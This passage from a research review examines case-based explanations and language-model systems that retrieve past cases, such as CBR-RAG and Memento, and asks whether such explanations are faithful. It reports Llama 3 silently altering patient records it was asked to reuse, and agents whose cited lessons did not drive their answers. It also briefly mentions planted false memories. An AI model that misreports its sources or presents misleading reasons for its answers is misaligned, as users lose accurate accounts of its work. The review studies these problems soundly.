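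Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy. Someone who knows Claire could recognise her from her age, years of driving and mileage, and would then learn about her accident. Leake acknowledges that there has been relatively little research on privacy, and cites work by Montenegro and colleagues on protecting it in visual case-based explanations. Leake also points out that other styles of explanation have drawbacks, such as revealing what a company has learned from its data. Those drawbacks don't reduce the risk to Claire, who gains nothing from the explanation.

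One partial remedy the studies suggest is to use broad categories and report a count, as Dodge and colleagues did for Iliana. This hides individuals better than a full record does, but not completely. If all 10 people in a category had reoffended, anyone who knew that a neighbour was among them would learn that the neighbour had reoffended. Another remedy is to show an artificial case, which exposes no real person's record directly but, like an artificial counterfactual, is much weaker evidence. For loans and medical records, a case that reveals more about a real person can support the answer better but is harder to share.

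### Leake's four variants

Leake argues that Dodge's criticism applies mainly to the most basic kind of case-based explanation, and distinguishes four variants. They differ in whether the system's reasoning determines which case the user sees and whether the user learns why the case is relevant.

| Variant | Tied to the system's reasoning? | Relevance explained? | Example for a loan that a neural network refuses |
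|---|---|---|---|
| CBE₀ | No | No | A separate program shows a similar applicant who failed to repay |
| CBE_C | Yes | No | A twin system chooses the applicant, using information from the network |
| CBE_R | No | Yes | A separate program shows an applicant and explains that both have large debts for their income |
| CBE_CR | Yes | Yes | A twin system chooses the applicant and shows which shared features mattered to the network |

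According to Leake, all four can establish trust in an answer, but only the two tied to the system's reasoning can establish trust in the system. A bank that wanted to check its network for discrimination would therefore need one of those two. This distinction is close to the one between justification and transparency.

The scheme answers Dodge's claim that cases are sound only for nearest-neighbour models, but less fully than the table suggests. Cases can be more or less closely tied to a system's reasoning, and even perfect agreement between twins doesn't establish that connection.

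There is also little evidence that explaining why a past case is relevant helps. When Gates and colleagues added a comparison table to the nearest neighbour in their blood-alcohol experiment, ratings did not improve significantly. They mention a study by Lamy and colleagues in which 11 people responded very positively to a visual display of similarity between breast cancer cases. Both results may be right, because relevance is harder to judge in medical cases than in blood-alcohol cases.

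Trust in an answer is also worth little if the answer is wrong. The insulin examples made people more willing to follow the advice in general, and Leake's scheme does not distinguish that effect from justified trust.

### When people follow the advice

Casolin and colleagues measured this difference with 274 people who identified birds in photographs. Participants named the species, saw an AI system's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The system was right about 7 of the 12 birds. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw highlighted features, the two most similar training images, or those images with highlighting.

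Recording both answers allowed the researchers to calculate two kinds of appropriate reliance:

reliance on the AI = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / wrong first answers where the AI was right

self-reliance = right first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer / right first answers where the AI was wrong

For example, suppose a participant starts out wrong about four birds that the system gets right, and right about three that it gets wrong. If they accept two of the four correct suggestions and reject two of the three wrong ones, they score 50% for reliance on the AI and 67% for self-reliance. They gain only one bird, because the wrong suggestion they accepted cancels out one of the correct ones.

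| Explanation | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Reliance on the AI | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar images | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar images with highlighting | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw similar images, with or without highlighting, accepted more good suggestions than people who saw only highlighted features, but they rejected fewer bad suggestions than people who saw no explanation. The images made people more willing to change their minds but did not help them judge when they should. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with plain similar images and by 7.2 with no explanation.

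A second task helps to explain why. Participants had to predict the system's answer for four new photographs using only the explanation. When the system was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, people who saw similar images predicted its answer correctly 34 percentage points more often than those who saw highlighted features. The images showed which species the system had chosen. But when it mistook one species for another, they showed birds of the wrong species that resembled the one in the photograph, much like the zeros that resembled a 6.

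Leake conjectured that people who are better at reasoning from cases in a domain will find case-based explanations both more useful and more compelling. The bird study supports only the second part, since it suggests that skilled users may find cases compelling without making better decisions. The differences in reliance appeared among participants who were good at the task unaided. Compared with highlighted features, similar images made them somewhat more likely to accept good suggestions and somewhat less likely to resist bad ones. Casolin and colleagues also cite Morrison and colleagues' finding that bird experts were more easily misled when examples supported a wrong suggestion.

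Evidence from professionals at work is still scarce. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from images, with the help of a model that explains its estimates with prototypes. They examined how much the clinicians varied in trust, reliance and performance, and developed a new measure of appropriate reliance. A sample of ten is enough to show that an explanation can affect clinicians differently, but too small to establish whether such explanations help clinicians in general.

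Cases do better in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether AI models can stand in for people in experiments on explanations. In the human results it uses for comparison, nearest neighbours rank first on both tasks, ahead of highlighted features and a control condition. In the version for AI models, the control has no AI prediction, so beating it may show only that advice helps. The comparison with highlighted features is more informative because both displays include the same prediction.

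Differences between the displays may explain some of the disagreement. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* shows each nearest neighbour with its true label and the label the AI gave it, whereas Casolin and colleagues deliberately left out both. The labels let a user see when the system has misclassified a very similar case, which is a good reason to doubt its current suggestion. A similar image without labels can only make the suggestion look plausible.

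## Language-model systems that retrieve past cases

Many developers of case-based programs gave up on adaptation because it needs so much domain knowledge. Large language models, which generate text after training on vast amounts of it, offer an easier way to adapt cases. A program can put a past case into the model's prompt, the text it receives as input, and instruct the model to fit the old solution to the new problem. Developers then don't have to write adaptation rules, but no one can read the rules the model follows.

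*A Case-Based Persistent Memory for a Large Language Model* (2023) was an early proposal to combine case-based reasoning with a language model. In the research manifesto *Case-Based Reasoning Meets Large Language Models*, Bach, Bergmann and colleagues (2025) argue that each method can make up for the other's weaknesses. Language models are flexible and have broad general knowledge, but they have trouble with accuracy and explainability, and their memory is limited. Case-based programs store past experiences but need people to supply much of their knowledge. In *LLsiM*, for example, Lenz, Hoffmann and Bergmann (2025) propose that language models judge the similarity of cases, so that experts don't have to define a similarity measure by hand. In *EXAR*, Bergmann, Brand and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed sequences such as the four-step cycle limit a program's ability to adapt.

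### CBR-RAG: answering legal questions with past answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a language model extra information. A program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. *CBR-RAG* (Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues, 2024) replaces the documents with 2,084 cases about Australian law. Each case contains a question, an answer, a supporting passage from a legal document, and the names, places and other entities in that passage. In one case, the question is how a 2015 judgment clarified the "reasonable grounds" for a search without a warrant. The answer is that there must be specific facts that point to a crime, and that a person's location or behaviour is not enough.

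Unlike HYPO's precedents, these cases contain questions and answers that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from legal documents. The researchers checked a random sample for errors. A user who reads a retrieved case sees a real legal passage alongside GPT-4's account of it.

To find cases, the program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with related meanings. It then compares the new question with three parts of each case:

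score = 0.25 · sim(question) + 0.40 · sim(passage) + 0.35 · sim(entities)

Suppose one case has a very similar question (0.9) but a less relevant passage (0.6) and entities (0.5), for a score of 0.64. Another has a less similar question (0.7) but a closer passage and entities (0.8 each), for a score of 0.775. The program would rank the second case higher, although a program that compared only questions would rank the first higher.

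The program adds the best cases to the prompt, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, writes an answer. The cycle stops there, so nothing tests the answer and the program does not store it.

Wiratunga and colleagues used 32 test questions, each of which Mistral had written from two past cases that mentioned the same law, so that answering it required information from both. They scored each answer by how similar its embedding was to that of a reference answer. The average score was 0.8967 without cases and 0.9141 with three full cases and the best embeddings, a statistically significant improvement of about 2%. Showing the full case worked better than showing only the passage in four of six comparisons.

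This is modest evidence that the cases made the answers more accurate. Two answers can have similar embeddings because they discuss the same law in similar words, even if one calls a search lawful and the other unlawful. The reference answers also came from Mistral, and no lawyer assessed the results. Wiratunga and colleagues attribute the high score without cases to what the model had learned in training. If so, a user can't assume that an answer was based on the cases shown with it.

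### Memento: an agent that stores its own attempts

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a search engine. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built one that researches questions online and learns from its attempts without any further training of the language models. Each case contains a task, the plan for it and whether the plan succeeded. The agent works as follows:

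1. It retrieves a few past cases, which can include failures.
2. GPT-4.1 reads them with the new task and writes a plan.
3. A second model, o3 or o4-mini, carries out the parts of the plan using tools. GPT-4.1 reviews the results and plans again if the task is unfinished.
4. The agent stores the task, the final plan and the outcome as a new case.

This is much closer to Aamodt and Plaza's cycle than CBR-RAG is. The weak point is the check on the solution. In the experiments, the agent could learn whether it had succeeded because the test questions had known answers. In ordinary use, a person or another system would have to judge whether the plan had worked. If another language model did this, it could label a failed plan a success, and the agent would reuse the plan.

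Memento has two ways to choose cases. The simpler one retrieves the tasks with the most similar embeddings. The other uses a small neural network to estimate Q, the probability that the agent will succeed at the new task if it sees a given case. After each attempt, training reduces this error:

error = −r · log Q − (1 − r) · log(1 − Q)

Here r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the network estimated 0.9, the error is 0.11 if the agent succeeded and 2.30 if it failed. After a failure, the network learns to rate that case lower for similar tasks. Smyth and Keane's program also looked beyond similarity, but it assessed how easy a case would be to adapt. Memento's network gives only a probability, so a user may not see why an apparently unrelated case ranked first.

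The cases improved the agent's results on three sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini judged how well the answers matched the correct ones:

| Questions | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (advanced academic questions) | 17.4% | 24.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| DeepResearcher (questions for web research) | 72.2% | 80.4% |

Most of the benefit came from the first case. In a separate test on the DeepResearcher questions, the score was 72.2% with no cases, 77.9% with one, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32.

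Another experiment suggests that the cases help less. Zhou and colleagues ran the agent on the DeepResearcher questions for five rounds and present its rising accuracy as evidence that it learns from experience. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% when the neural network chose cases, but it rose slightly more, from 78.7% to 84.5%, without any cases. Something other than the stored cases must therefore explain most of the improvement, and by the fifth round the cases added only about one percentage point.

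Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for how the agent chooses a plan:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

The left side is the probability of plan a for task s, given the case base M. On the right, μ is the probability of retrieving case c, p is the probability that the language model writes plan a after reading the task and that case, and the sum runs over all the cases. Suppose the model would write plan a with probability 0.7 whichever case it read. The choice of case would then make no difference to the plan, but the agent would still have retrieved a case before planning, and a user who saw that case would naturally assume the plan came from it.

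### When the model changes the case

A language model can also misreport the case it is supposed to use. In *Case Hallucinations and Steps Toward Repair*, Wilkerson and Leake (2025) gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, records of past emergency patients and asked it to judge how urgently a new patient needed care. In one version, the model had to pick the most similar of ten past patients and adapt that patient's urgency score.

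In 8 of 25 tests, Llama 3 changed at least one detail of the patient it picked. When it also had to pick a second patient, it changed that patient's record in 17 of 25 tests. The older Llama 2 changed none of its first choices and one of its second choices. The changes never affected more than two details, which makes them hard for a user to notice. But a small change can matter, since a patient with a heart rate of 103 may need care sooner than one with a heart rate of 80.

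Wilkerson and Leake added a program that compares the model's version of the records with the stored ones and prompts the model for corrections up to three times. With the model's randomness setting at zero, this reduced the share of altered records from 32% to 8% for first choices and from 68% to 12% for second choices. Unexpectedly, it also reduced accuracy in most tests. When the model picked a single patient, the share of correct urgency scores fell from 40% to 28%.

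That is a difference of three patients, so it could be due to chance. Wilkerson and Leake suggest that some altered records were useful additions to the case base. The model may also have changed details to fit an answer it was already likely to give, which would make the altered record a rationalisation. Showing the stored record instead of the model's version would guarantee that the user sees a real patient. But if the model had reasoned from the altered version, the accurate record would be a less faithful explanation.

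Llama 3 made no such changes when a conventional similarity measure had already chosen one or two patients for it. This result supports leaving retrieval to a separate program, as CBR-RAG and Memento do. In earlier tests, language models picked the same patients as the similarity measure only 4% to 32% of the time.

### Does the answer depend on the case?

The simplest test is to compare a model's answers with and without cases. Yin and Leake tried this in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse* (2026), using a program that stores a model's past questions and answers and feedback on whether each answer was right. In one version, the model adds its own explanation of each mistake. In another, the model gets a second attempt, and the program stores only cases that end in a correct answer.

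The first version was significantly more accurate than the model alone in 4 of 18 combinations of model and subject. The largest gain was for Microsoft's phi-4 in mathematics, from 78.8% to 90.9%.

However, cases can affect more answers than the change in overall accuracy suggests. In history, the second version helped OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano answer 23 questions that it had missed without cases, but the total number of correct answers rose by only 11, so the model must have missed 12 others that it had answered correctly on its own. In all, 35 of 687 answers changed from wrong to right or right to wrong after cases were added, about three times the net gain.

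Counting changed answers does not show that the content of the past case mattered. A model might do better because the case shows it how to lay out an answer, or because the prompt is longer. To separate these effects, an experiment has to keep the prompt's format the same and change the case.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, did this with four agents that learn from stored experience. Some of them store detailed records of successful attempts, which are cases in all but name. Some also store, or store only, short general lessons such as advice to check a person's exact name when search results conflict. The researchers altered the records in three ways:

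- They deleted the contents but kept the heading that introduced them.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They replaced the records with ones from unrelated tasks.

They deleted or replaced the lessons too, and in other tests garbled them or put meaningless symbols in their place.

On most tasks, including chores in a simulated home and purchases from a simulated shop, the agents' success fell substantially when the researchers emptied the detailed records or replaced them with unrelated ones. Unrelated records could have lowered success by misleading the agents, but empty records could not, so the drop in both conditions is good evidence that the agents had been relying on the originals.

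The lessons had much less influence. ReasoningBank, an agent that stores only lessons, did worse on four kinds of website task when the researchers removed the lessons section. But with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols in its place, the agent did about as well as with the real lessons. Showing a user those lessons as the reason for the agent's success would have been misleading.

Even detailed records made little difference when the agent had to answer factual questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from ExpeL, an agent that uses both records and lessons, on two sets of 100 questions:

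| What the researchers changed | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 48% |
| Emptied the records | 65% | 43% |
| Shuffled the steps in the records | 63% | 46% |
| Used records from unrelated tasks | 63% | 47% |
| Used unrelated lessons | 65% | 45% |

With only 100 questions in each set, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues think the models could already answer the questions without the records. As in the history test, though, accuracy could stay stable while some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

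Both sets of questions are also part of the DeepResearcher collection, where cases raised Memento's scores from 90.0% to 94.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 43.8% to 53.3% on MuSiQue. The results don't contradict each other, because the agents used different models and scoring methods. Zhou and colleagues compared retrieved cases with no cases but did not test unrelated ones, so Memento's gain could come from the content of the retrieved plans or from having any good plan as an example. The retrieved case would be a good explanation only if the gain came from its content. CBR-RAG's evaluation doesn't settle this question either, so the best available evidence about whether such systems use their cases comes from other agents.

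*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that agents tend to follow past successes, which can lead to errors when circumstances change slightly. It describes extracting general lessons from groups of similar attempts as a remedy, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may ignore those lessons. Detailed records are probably also better for explanation, because a user can compare them with the new task and notice what has changed.

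### Making the use of a case easier to check

A system can choose cases by their effect on the answer. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method that estimates whether each memory improves the model's answer and keeps only those with a positive and stable effect. On questions about long conversations, the method gave the best balance between good answers and reliable choices of memory, and it avoided the false memories the researchers had planted. A case-based program that worked this way could show users how the answer would probably change without a case, but not how the model had adapted that case.

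Developers can also make the model compare the case with the query step by step. McConomy, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, tested this on descriptions of AI systems in the property business. They gave three models 87 patterns of risk generalised from past incidents and research. For each candidate pattern, the model had to state whether each of the pattern's conditions was present, partly present or absent, and quote evidence from the description.

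The results depended heavily on the model. An expert had picked the five most relevant patterns for each system. xAI's Grok included 53% of these in its top ten with a plain prompt and 83% with the structured comparison. GPT-4o went from 50% to 45%, a difference that was not significant, and DeepSeek R1 ran out of space before finishing its answer in all 30 attempts. The expert was also the lead author, but fixed the choices before the models ran.

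The quotations let a user check each condition against the description, which would expose alterations like the one Llama 3 made. But the model writes both the comparison and the final ranking, and McConomy and colleagues did not test whether changing the comparison would change the ranking.

A more reliable option is to use explicit rules for the legal reasoning instead of a language model. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) combines language models with a symbolic framework whose rules determine what follows from the factors in past cases. Language models struggled with case-based reasoning on their own, and the symbolic part became more important as the number of factors grew. The language model still has to identify the factors in the text, which it did with only about 80% accuracy even when the past case was relevant. The rules may therefore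 apply a precedent correctly to the wrong facts, but a lawyer can find that mistake by comparing the list of factors with the original text.
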